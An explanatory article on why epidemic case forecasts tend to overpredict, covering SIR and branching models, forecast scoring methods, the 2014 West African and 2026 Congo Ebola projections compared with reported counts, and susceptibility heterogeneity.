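# Why epidemic forecasts overpredict case counts, and how they improve as data accumulate

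## How a case forecast is made and how its error is measured

An epidemic forecast is an estimate, made during an outbreak, of how many people will fall ill by some later date. Health ministries and hospitals use these estimates to decide how many beds to open and how much vaccine to order. Forecasters usually estimate either incidence (the number of new cases in a period such as a week) or the cumulative count (all cases since the outbreak began).

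Epidemic forecasts have a reputation for overpredicting cases. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, recall "sensational overestimates" during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 and again during COVID-19, and warn that overconfident predictions reduce trust in modellers. Testing this reputation requires knowing what the modeller was calculating, how far ahead, and how the error was measured, because the results differ between measures more than one might expect.

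### The SIR model

Many forecasts start from the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model or an elaboration of it. The model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and can pass it on, and R who no longer can. The three numbers change over time t according to three equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone around were susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. Multiplying by S/N accounts for contacts with people who have already had the disease. The number of new infections per day is βSI/N. To get reported cases, a forecaster multiplies this by the ascertainment, the share of infections that reach the official count.

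The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is being done to slow the spread. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average at a given time, given the immunity, behaviour and control measures at that time. In their review of statistical methods, *Infectious Disease Modeling*, Huang and Morris (2025) give its simplest form as Rt = R0 × S/N and point out that it omits changes in contact and the effect of control measures. When Rt drops below 1, the number of infectious people shrinks. In the basic SIR model, this happens only when enough susceptible people have been infected, so the model cannot represent an epidemic that ends because people became more careful.

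At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate r = β − γ, which equals γ(R0 − 1), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. If R0 is 2 and people stay infectious for 10 days on average, r is 0.1 per day and cases double about every seven days.

*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) defines the growth rate as the rate of change of the logarithm of incidence, which a modeller can estimate from the case curve alone. A reproduction number (Rt) of 2 means that each generation of infections is about twice the size of the last, whether a generation takes three days or three weeks. Converting between the two requires the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that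 person causes, and the result depends on the distribution assumed for that interval. In the SIR model, R0 = 1 + r/γ, where r is the growth rate and 1/γ is the mean generation interval. If every interval has the same length T, R0 = e^(rT), the version that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses. With r = 0.1 per day and a mean interval of 10 days, the SIR formula gives 2 and the fixed-interval formula gives 2.7 from the same case curve.

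This hardly matters for a two-week forecast, which depends almost entirely on the growth rate. It matters much more for a long forecast, because R0 determines when the modelled epidemic peaks and how many people it infects in total (its final size). Siegenfeld, Kollepara and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, criticise much of the literature for setting 1/γ equal to the mean generation interval, even though real intervals do not follow the distribution that the SIR equations imply. They are more worried by the assumptions that all people are equally susceptible and equally likely to meet, that chance plays no part, and that nobody's behaviour changes.

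To turn the equations into a forecast, a modeller finds the parameter values whose curve fits the counts so far, then extends that curve past the last observation. The usual fitting methods are least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between curve and counts, and maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable.

### Branching processes and fitted curves

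The SIR equations describe smooth flows, so they are a poor guide to an outbreak of a dozen people. A branching process handles small numbers better. Each case infects a random number of others, each of those does the same, and the modeller simulates the process many times. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* describes a version in which the number of people infected by one case has mean R and dispersion parameter k. A lower k means that infections are concentrated among fewer cases. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, about 74 per cent of cases infect nobody. Many simulated outbreaks then die out by chance and a few grow very large, so the simulations give a range of possible outcomes, whereas the SIR model gives a single curve.

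Other forecasters fit a curve to the case counts without modelling transmission. The simplest curve is the exponential. The logistic curve and its generalisation, the Richards curve, let the cumulative count C level off at a ceiling K. Both follow dC/dt = rC[1 − (C/K)^α], where α = 1 gives the logistic. Some curves allow for sub-exponential growth, in which the doubling time lengthens as the outbreak grows. Time-series models such as ARIMA predict the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors.

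A tutorial, *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, fitted four of these models to one simulated epidemic. The exponential model's estimates fell quickly as the fitting window lengthened. The logistic and Richards estimates held steady for windows ending by the peak, and the SIR estimate held steady for every window up to the whole epidemic. The SIR model had an advantage because the epidemic was simulated with a closely related model. The exponential result is more informative because it shows that fitting a pure exponential to an epidemic whose growth is already slowing gives a growth rate that depends on where the data stop.

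### Forecasts, scenarios and horizon

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forecasts, which model "what will happen", from scenario projections, which model "what would happen if". A scenario projection gives the course of the epidemic under stated conditions, such as a certain level of vaccination, without claiming that those conditions will hold. It can therefore differ from the actual course because the conditions did not occur or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them.

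The Hub, which pooled projections from several American modelling teams, shows how hard it is afterwards to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. New virus variants that the scenarios had not included made their assumptions wrong after 22 weeks on average. To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues scored only the 31 per cent of scenario-weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to what happened.

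A projection that assumes no intervention is not an overprediction just because somebody intervened. A "status quo" projection, which assumes that present conditions continue, is strictly conditional too, but readers take it as a statement of what will happen, and Howerton and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between projections and forecasts. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the modeller Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London similarly complained that people in policy discussions lump forecasts together with projections and scenarios, and with nowcasts, which estimate the current number of cases while reports are still coming in.

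A true forecast can be tested against observations that were not used to fit the model. This out-of-sample test is needed because a curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit every past count closely and still predict the next week badly. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting* compares 12 models on chickenpox data from Nanjing. It treats its predictions for 2024 and 2025 as forecasts, since they were checked against held-back counts, and its figures for 2026 and 2027 as only conditional projections.

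A forecast's horizon is how far it extends beyond the last observation. Error grows with the horizon, and this growth is easy to underestimate. If cases double every 20 days in one outbreak and every 25 days in another, then over 90 days incidence grows by a factor of 2^(90/20), about 23, in the first and 2^(90/25), about 12, in the second.

| Horizon | Growth, 20-day doubling | Growth, 25-day doubling | Ratio of the two |
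|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.10 |
| 28 days | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.21 |
| 90 days | 23-fold | 12-fold | 1.87 |
| 180 days | 512-fold | 147-fold | 3.48 |

The two growth rates differ by only 0.0069 per day. With a mean generation interval of 10 days, the SIR formula gives reproduction numbers of 1.35 and 1.28, about five per cent apart. A growth rate that is too high by ε inflates the forecast by a factor of e^(εt) after t days. A forecaster who uses 1.35 when the true value is 1.28 will therefore predict about 10 per cent too many cases at two weeks and nearly double the correct number at three months.

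Brouwer and colleagues regard projections beyond two weeks as generally unreliable while an outbreak is growing exponentially. In their example of COVID-19 in Michigan, a model fitted to the four weeks before 1 November 2020 projected 6,600 reported cases a day two weeks later, with a 95 per cent range of 4,100 to 12,000. For an earlier phase, starting from one infected person and with no local data, they projected 4,100 a day after six weeks, with a range of 1,500 to 15,100. The top of the range is about three times the bottom in the first projection and ten times in the second. Both ranges depend partly on assumptions. For the November projection, they let the fitted parameters vary by 25 per cent either way, as a rule of thumb.

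### Ratios and percentages

The simplest measure of error for a single-number forecast is the ratio of predicted to observed cases. A ratio of 2 means the forecast predicted twice as many cases as were counted, and 0.5 means it predicted half as many. The absolute percentage error is the gap between the two numbers divided by the observed one. It cannot exceed 100 per cent when a forecast is too low, but it has no upper limit when a forecast is too high. If 1,000 cases occur, forecasts of 10,000 and 100 are both off by a factor of ten, but their percentage errors are 900 and 90 per cent.

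A table of average percentage errors will therefore make a few forecasts that were too high look much worse than many that were too low. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) advises caution with the measure for a related reason. A forecaster who tries to minimise it does best to report a value that is neither the median nor the mean of their predictive distribution.

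### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Modern forecasts usually come with prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within them. In the Scenario Modeling Hub, the 95 per cent intervals of the combined projection contained 79 per cent of the case counts later observed, and those of the typical individual model only about 40 per cent, even in the weeks when the scenarios were close to reality. The intervals were much too narrow. Coverage doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, and a forecaster can always raise it by making the intervals too wide to be useful.

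The interval score deals with both problems. Take a central interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α (0.05 for a 95 per cent interval). Its score, where lower is better, is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u,

and simply the width u − l if y falls inside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median forecast m:

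WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each interval adds to the sum in brackets the number of cases by which the outcome lies outside it, plus α/2 times its width. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected American forecasts during the pandemic, used 11 intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the sum of penalties for interval width, overprediction and underprediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 180 cases and an 80 per cent interval from 100 to 300, and 60 cases occur. With that one interval, the WIS is (60 + 20 + 40)/1.5 = 80, of which 13 comes from width and 67 from overprediction. If the forecaster had given only the median, the score would have been the absolute error, 120.

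Bracher and colleagues used the split to compare two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts of the 2016–17 American influenza season. The models' intervals were similar in width, but KCDE's average score was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35, because SARIMA had larger penalties for missed outcomes. Both models' intervals were too wide, as the 80 per cent intervals contained 100 per cent of outcomes for KCDE and 88 per cent for SARIMA.

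The WIS and the older logarithmic score are both proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The two scores can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compared a broad forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, supposing that 190 occurred. The broad forecast has the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The narrower forecast has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better) because it was nearer. These figures are from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the original ones.

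The WIS has since become the field's de facto standard, according to *EpiFlow* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting from wastewater. Evaluators often report it as relative WIS, a model's average score ratio against its competitors. A value below 1 means the model did better than average.

### Natural and logarithmic scales

On the natural scale, error is measured in number of cases. If the true count is 1,000, a forecast ten times too high has an error of 9,000, while a forecast ten times too low has an error of 900. The WIS has the same imbalance because it also measures distance in cases. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, trace the imbalance to exponential growth. If two forecasters misjudge the growth rate by the same ε, one too low and one too high, the low forecaster's error after t days is e^(−εt) times the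 high forecaster's, a ratio that is always less than 1 and falls as the horizon lengthens.

One remedy is to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring. A forecast that is ten times too high or ten times too low then has an absolute error of ln 10, about 2.3. For a single-number forecast, the error on this scale equals the forecast horizon times the error in the average growth rate, so the score measures how well the forecaster predicted the epidemic's growth rate.

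If one forecaster overestimates the growth rate by 0.0069 per day and another underestimates it by the same amount, then after 90 days the first predicts 1.87 times the true incidence and the second 0.54 times. Their average is 1.20 times the truth, and after 180 days it is 1.88 times. Overestimates and underestimates of the growth rate are equally common here, yet the average forecast is far too high. A high average ratio of forecast to actual incidence is therefore weak evidence of systematic overprediction, meaning overprediction that happens more often than chance would produce. Better evidence is how often forecasts exceed the actual count, and the average of the logged ratios.

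Bosse and colleagues used both the natural and logarithmic scales to score seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the natural scale, the largest penalties tended to be for predicting further rises after a peak had passed. The logarithmic scale reduced those penalties and gave more weight to failures to predict an upswing from low numbers. One model that often overpredicted compared better with the others on case forecasts under the logarithmic scale. The ensemble, which combined the participating models, scored best on both scales.

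The right scale depends on what the forecast is for. Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale because predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur, yet the two errors are equal as percentages or on a logarithmic scale. A hospital planner would surely agree. Logarithms are better for measuring how many times too high a forecast was, and whether forecasts are too high more often than too low. They work less well for small counts, which forecasters have to work with at the beginning of an outbreak. Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number first, but a forecast whose interval reached down to zero could still receive a very large penalty for the interval's width.

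## Two Ebola epidemics: cases projected and cases counted

The best-known overprediction in epidemic forecasting concerns Ebola, a severe viral disease spread by direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. An Ebola epidemic probably began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in the three countries. In September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone alone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. By that date, all three countries together had reported roughly 22,000.

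CDC modellers projected cases again in 2026 for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their headline figure was again far above the confirmed count, but several other forecasts of the epidemic were far below it.

### The EbolaResponse model

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues made the West African projection in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014), using EbolaResponse, a model they built in Excel. The model tracks infected people day by day. They incubate the virus for 6.3 days on average and are then infectious for six days. Those six days include any time between death and a traditional burial, when mourners may touch the body. The number of people they infect depends on where they spend the six days.

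| Where the patient is | People infected per day | People infected over six days |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital or an Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| At home or in the community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| At home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Rt is the average of the last column, weighted by the share of patients in each row. For Liberia in late August, Meltzer and colleagues put 10 per cent of patients in hospital and 8 per cent at home with precautions, which leaves 82 per cent without isolation:

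Rt = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

If patients on average infect others halfway through the infectious period, the mean generation interval is about 9.3 days. The fixed-interval formula then gives a growth rate of (ln 1.5) / 9.3, or 0.044 per day, and a doubling time of 16 days. That agrees with the 15 to 20 days that Meltzer and colleagues report for Liberia. In Sierra Leone, cases were doubling every 30 to 40 days.

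The same arithmetic explains the CDC's best-known policy target of having 70 per cent of patients in treatment units or under equivalent precautions. With 25 per cent in hospital and 45 per cent at home with precautions, Rt falls to 0.65, and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had grown.

Meltzer and colleagues fitted the model by eye, adjusting the daily risks, the share of patients in each category and the number of infected arrivals from elsewhere until the modelled total lay close to the reported one on a graph. The model gave 1,552 cases against 1,550 reported in Liberia on 28 August, and 1,112 against 1,117 in Sierra Leone. Such a close fit was almost inevitable with so many inputs to adjust.

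They also tested the model on about two weeks of data not used to fit it. It predicted a cumulative 2,618 cases in Liberia by 9 September, 8.8 per cent more than the country reported, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone by 13 September, about 7 per cent fewer than reported. These errors look small partly because a cumulative count includes all the cases already known when the forecast starts. For cases after 28 August alone, the model predicted about 1,070 in Liberia, 24 per cent more than the 860 reported, and about 390 in Sierra Leone, 22 per cent fewer than the 500 reported.

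For the long projection, Meltzer and colleagues assumed that late-August conditions would continue and ran the spreadsheet to 20 January, 145 days after the last data. Growth in the model slows only as the number of susceptible people shrinks, and by their account this matters little until the virus has infected 40 to 50 per cent of the population. The projected 550,000 cases were about five per cent of the two countries' inhabitants, so growth was still almost purely exponential when the projection ended. They multiplied the 550,000 by 2.5 to correct for missed cases, which gave 1.4 million. They estimated that factor from the number of hospital beds in use.

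CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projection with the reported counts on 27 December 2014, country by country.

| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.81 |

The overprediction was entirely for Liberia. With the same daily risks and the same assumption about the future, the same spreadsheet projected too few cases for Sierra Leone. The projection left out Guinea, which had some 3,000 of the roughly 22,000 cases reported by 20 January. Liberia and Sierra Leone therefore had about 19,000 reported cases, and the projected 550,000 was 29 times as many. The projection of 1.4 million can't be tested as directly because it includes unreported cases.

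### The condition that nothing would change

The CDC has replied to critics that the 550,000 cases described what would happen without further action. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), which accompanied the projection, called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Meltzer and colleagues had already written that the higher figures would become very unlikely as the promised aid took effect. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) repeated that the estimates showed what could happen "if nothing were done".

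The fullest defence of the projections after the epidemic is *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues. They describe the initial estimates as a worst case and say the projections helped lead American officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. They also cite a later assessment that the model's predictions closely matched the course of cases once interventions took effect.

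The CDC's projection was explicitly conditional, and its condition did not hold. It is harder to credit the projection, or the aid that followed it, with the whole difference between projected and counted cases. Liberia, which accounted for nearly all of the projected total, reported a peak of about 600 cases a week in mid-September, before the CDC published the projection on 26 September. The published warning therefore could not have stopped the rise there. CDC modellers later estimated that treatment units and community care prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and 31 October, but that estimate also depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

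The CDC's own intervention scenarios are a more direct test of the defence, because they assumed improvement. In one, the share of patients in treatment units starts to rise on 23 September and reaches 70 per cent on 22 December, and cases peak at 1,335 a day. Reported cases actually peaked at about 600 a week in Liberia and, two months later, at about 750 a week in Sierra Leone. Even if both peaks had fallen in the same week, the two countries would have reported fewer than 200 cases a day. The scenario's peak was therefore about seven times too high, even though it assumed a prompt and eventually very large response.

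The comparison is not perfectly fair, since isolation may have improved faster than the scenario assumed. Still, the claim of a close match can only refer to the shape of the curve, with its turning point and rapid decline, because the projected size was badly wrong. Other modellers who fitted Liberian and Sierra Leonean data in 2014 were even more pessimistic, and calculated that better contact tracing and infection control together would not halt the epidemic.

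The projection was also not strictly a worst case, because the model held transmission constant and transmission can increase, as the Sierra Leonean result illustrates. In 2014, Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be more appropriate to limit projections to shorter periods, such as three months, but the projection they published covered nearly five.

In January 2015 the CDC ran EbolaResponse again with reports up to 27 December, leaving the daily risks unchanged and assuming, as in September, no further change in behaviour or interventions. The model projected 8,400 reported cases in Liberia, 15,700 in Sierra Leone and 5,500 in Guinea by 20 March, 29,600 in total. The three countries' total was still only about 28,000 in November, so this projection was also too high, but by far less than a factor of 29. Liberia's cases were now falling and the projection covered 12 weeks, so assuming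 no change extended much less exponential growth than it had in September.

### The review of 66 modelling studies

One agency's projection is weak evidence about forecasting in general. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, searched the medical database PubMed in September 2015 and found 66 published studies that had modelled the epidemic. About three quarters of the 125 models in these studies represented transmission in some way, and the rest fitted curves. Fifteen of the publications gave numerical forecasts of cumulative cases. For the models that assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, Chretien and colleagues divided each predicted count by the first count WHO reported after the target date.

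Of these 22 "status quo" models, 18 predicted too many cases. If forecasts were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, 18 or more out of 22 would be too high about twice in a thousand tries. But the models were not independent, because they described the same epidemic, mostly with the same public data, and those fitted before Liberia's peak were likely to miss it for the same reason. The result is good evidence of systematic overprediction in West Africa in 2014–15, but much weaker evidence about the next epidemic.

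Chretien and colleagues then considered several features of the forecasts at once to see which went with a smaller mean absolute percentage error.

| Feature of the forecast | Change in mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| Made one week later in the epidemic | 14% lower |
| Reaching one week further ahead | 29% higher |
| Growth damped in some way | 90% lower |

If the weekly effects compound, a forecast made eight weeks later had about 30 per cent of the error, and a 12-week forecast had nearly eight times the error of a four-week one. Errors in the growth rate would produce about this increase with horizon. An error that rises by 29 per cent a week doubles every 19 days, and cases in Liberia had been doubling every 15 to 20 days, so forecasts that kept extrapolating Liberian growth after it had stopped would show about this pattern. Neither the country nor the number of model parameters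 made a statistically significant difference to the error.

Modellers damped their forecasts in several ways. Some added a term that made transmission decay over time, and others let contacts vary from place to place so that the virus could not spread evenly through a whole country. All of these techniques stop a forecast from growing exponentially for long. The result is relevant to the CDC's defence because these models also assumed the status quo, with no explicit new intervention. A modeller could avoid most of the error without predicting what governments would do, by not assuming that early growth would last.

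The 90 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, because percentage error penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low, which favours techniques that hold forecasts down. The review also covers only published work, and Chretien and colleagues know of modellers who supported the response directly but never published. Chretien and colleagues judged that early forecasts were reasonable for several weeks ahead and became progressively worse after that.

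Carias, O'Hagan and colleagues, including Meltzer, came to similar conclusions in *Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak* (2019), a review of 26 manuscripts that had forecast the epidemic while it was under way. Forecasts reaching less than two months ahead tended to be more accurate than those reaching more than ten weeks ahead, except for simple statistical models in which the rate of spread explicitly decayed. Two statistical models predicted case counts most reliably, but they could not estimate the effect of an intervention. Models of the SIR family could, but they needed data on Ebola that nobody had at the time.

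### Congo, 2026: the CDC's twelve scenarios

On 15 May 2026 the health ministries of Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. Most cases were in Ituri province in north-eastern Congo. By 2 June the two countries had a combined 378 confirmed cases. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) published the CDC's projections on 5 June in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*.

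Mooring and colleagues used a branching process. Each simulated outbreak starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal, and runs until it dies out or reaches 5,000 deaths. They needed to start from the real situation on 24 May, but nobody knew how many people had died by then. The Congolese public health institute had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones. The modellers therefore did the analysis three times, assuming 50, 100 and 200 deaths. Each time, they ran simulations until 500 outbreaks had reached the assumed number of deaths by 24 May, with the first death no later than 24 April.

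From 24 May they applied four levels of isolation, in which health workers find and isolate 20, 50, 70 or 95 per cent of people with symptoms, after an average delay of two days. An isolated patient infects nobody. The three death counts and four isolation levels make twelve scenarios, each ending on 22 August, after 90 days. This was a more cautious design than the one of 2014, with a shorter horizon and with probabilities in place of a single curve. With 50 deaths assumed, the results were:

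| Share of patients isolated | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

The 65 per cent figure drew the most attention, and a speaker at the press briefing recorded in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) rounded it to two out of three. Projected case counts rose with the assumed starting death toll. With 100 deaths, 76 per cent of simulations at 20 per cent isolation reached 20,000 cases. With 200 deaths, there was a 42 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases even at 70 per cent isolation.

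The 2026 data had little influence on the growth in these simulations. Mooring and colleagues took their range for R0 from earlier Ebola outbreaks, and calibration barely changed it, giving a median of 2.51. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) objected to this figure within two weeks. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) compared it with an estimate of 1.37 (95 per cent interval 0.85 to 2.02) for a 2012 outbreak of the same virus, and concluded that the projections might be too high. It also noted that the model left out changes in behaviour, such as avoiding sick people, a limitation that Mooring and colleagues had listed themselves. But an estimate from the 2026 outbreak itself, by the modelling group Epiforecasts, ran from 1.29 to 3.06, so the CDC's median was high but consistent with the data.

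### What WHO counted

On the target date, 22 August, Congo had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases' *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). The confirmed cases were 28 per cent of the 20,000 in the headline, and the deaths were 66 per cent of the 4,000.

WHO (2026) reported 1,460 confirmed Congolese cases on 1 July. Three days later, an independent tally by Global.health (2026) had 1,528, in line with the official count. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the total at 3,605 on 30 July. Later bulletins under the same title gave 5,794 cases and 2,786 deaths on 26 August, and 10,668 cases and 5,198 deaths on 3 November. WHO's latest figures, for 2 December, are 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths. The average number of new confirmed cases or deaths per day is the increase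 between two reports divided by the number of days between them.

| Period in 2026 | Confirmed cases at the end | New cases per day | New deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June – 1 July | 1,460 | 38 | 13 |
| 1 July – 30 July | 3,605 | 74 | 39 |
| 30 July – 26 August | 5,794 | 81 | 44 |
| 26 August – 3 November | 10,668 | 71 | 35 |
| 3 November – 2 December | 12,550 | 65 | 35 |

Daily cases doubled between June and July but have stayed roughly level since, averaging between 65 and 81 for five months. Congo passed 10,000 confirmed cases in late October, about nine weeks after the CDC's target date.

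A level case curve means Rt is close to 1, and none of the CDC's four isolation levels produces that at the median R0. If isolation worked instantly, Rt would be 2.51 × 0.8, or about 2.0, at 20 per cent isolation, about 1.3 at 50 per cent and about 0.75 at 70 per cent. The two-day delay makes the true values somewhat higher. Steady incidence would need at least 60 per cent isolation, a lower R0 or more cautious behaviour. A steady count could also mean that laboratories and field teams were confirming as many cases as they could.

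### Whether 20,000 was too high

The projection of 20,000 covers everyone infected, while WHO's count of 5,514 covers only people with a positive laboratory test, so the projection was not necessarily nearly four times too high. Epiforecasts estimated that there had been between 2,321 and 8,011 infections by 13 June, against 782 confirmed cases, a ratio of 3.0 to 10.2. If that ratio had still held on 22 August, the true total would have been between about 16,500 and 56,000, with 20,000 near the low end. The ratio may have changed by then, although WHO was still reporting problems with timely case detection in late August.

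Deaths give a rough estimate of the ratio in August, since surveillance teams are less likely to miss a death than a mild illness. The CDC's model assumed that about 33 per cent of infected people die, in line with the Bundibugyo outbreaks of 2007 and 2012. Among confirmed cases in August 2026, the share who had died was 48 per cent. If 33 per cent is right, 2,642 deaths imply about 8,000 infections, nearly 50 per cent more than Congo had confirmed. If this outbreak is deadlier, the implied number is smaller. An outbreak of 20,000 would have produced about 6,600 deaths, so teams would have had to miss three deaths in every five. That is possible where insecurity keeps them out of whole districts, but it is a strong assumption.

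The share of patients whom health workers isolated is also unknown, and the 65 per cent chance applied only if that share was 20 per cent. Judged by cases alone, the summer looks like one of the better scenarios, with 50 deaths assumed at the start and 70 per cent of patients isolated. In that scenario, 94 per cent of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases. But it fits the deaths badly, because only 10 per cent of its simulations reached 2,000 deaths and Congo had confirmed 2,642. With 100 deaths assumed at the start, 27 per cent of simulations reached 2,000, which makes 70 per cent isolation easier to reconcile with the death count.

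Later evidence suggests that isolation was patchy. Of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and 3 November, WHO placed 335 in the community and 177 in treatment centres. These figures may understate the share of patients isolated, because people who reach a treatment centre may be more likely to survive, and they come from two months after the projection ended. But they make it hard to believe that health workers were isolating nearly everybody.

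As a prediction for 22 August, 20,000 cases was probably too high by a factor of two or more. It is still unclear whether the model was wrong about what 20 per cent isolation would lead to, because nobody has shown that isolation was that low.

### Forecasts that were too low

Other forecasts of the same epidemic were too low. A WHO study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* projected 990 cases in Congo by late June. The country had 782 confirmed cases on 13 June and 1,460 on 1 July, so the count passed 990 around 20 June and was nearly 50% above the projection by the end of the month.

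Amateur and professional forecasters who pooled their judgement did no better. For Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), a question on a public forecasting website, the community forecast was 187 deaths by 31 May, and the answer was 301. In early June the site's forecast for confirmed cases was 1,442 by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. Congo's count passed the first number around 1 July and the second about a month later, and by 26 August it was four times the forecast for 1 September. Past outbreaks gave forecasters some reason to expect a small epidemic, since by early June this was already the largest Bundibugyo outbreak on record.

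Growth curves fitted to the official Congolese reports up to 14 July, when the count was 2,073, also projected too few cases. A logistic curve levelled off at about 2,600 cases by mid-January 2027, with a 95 per cent interval of 2,446 to 2,980. A Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more gradually, gave about 3,900, with an interval of 3,519 to 4,668. The count had passed the top of the first interval by 30 July and the top of the second by 26 August. Assuming that the early-July average of 48 new cases a day would continue gave about 10,800 by mid-January. The count reached that number in the first week of November.

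Logistic and Gompertz curves do not let exponential growth continue, which cut the error by 90 per cent in the West African review. In Congo they did worse than a straight line, which was itself too low. These curves treat a slowdown as a sign that cases are approaching a ceiling. Growth in Congo did slow in June and July, but daily cases then settled at a high level.

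## Differences in susceptibility and contact between people

Neither Ebola epidemic came close to running out of people to infect. An influenza or COVID-19 epidemic can, and the forecast of its total size then depends on how quickly the number of susceptible people falls. The SIR model calculates this as if everyone were alike, but people differ in how easily they catch a disease and in how many others they meet. Epidemiologists call this variation heterogeneity and a model without it homogeneous.

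### Selective depletion

If half of a population is three times as easy to infect as the other half, three of every four early infections occur in the more susceptible half. As the epidemic spreads, fewer people remain uninfected, and those who do are harder to infect on average, though no individual's susceptibility has changed. Both effects lower Rt, but the SIR model includes only the first. The second is called selective depletion. Demographers see the same effect in death rates, because the frailest members of a generation die first and the survivors seem to grow hardier with age.

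Rose, Medford and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models*, calculated how fast average susceptibility falls as a disease spreads. They gave each person a fixed relative susceptibility, with an initial average of 1. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which many people are well below the average and a few are far above it, newly infected people are on average twice as susceptible as those still at risk. By the time 10 per cent of people have caught the disease, the average susceptibility of the rest has therefore also fallen by 10 per cent. Each infectious person then causes new infections at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the original rate, compared with 0.9 in the SIR model.

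The exponential belongs to the gamma family of distributions, whose spread depends on a single parameter. Here that parameter is v, the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. If s is the share of people still susceptible, their average susceptibility is s^v, and

Rt = R0 × s^(1+v)

With v = 0 everyone is alike and this is the SIR formula. The exponential distribution has v = 1. A population with v = 4 roughly follows an "80:20" rule, in which the most susceptible fifth of people account for about 80 per cent of all susceptibility. A gamma distribution keeps its shape as infection removes people, and Rose and colleagues show that many other distributions drift towards a gamma during an epidemic. The drift can be slow, and in their two-peaked and uniform examples the epidemic ended before the distribution had moved far towards a gamma.

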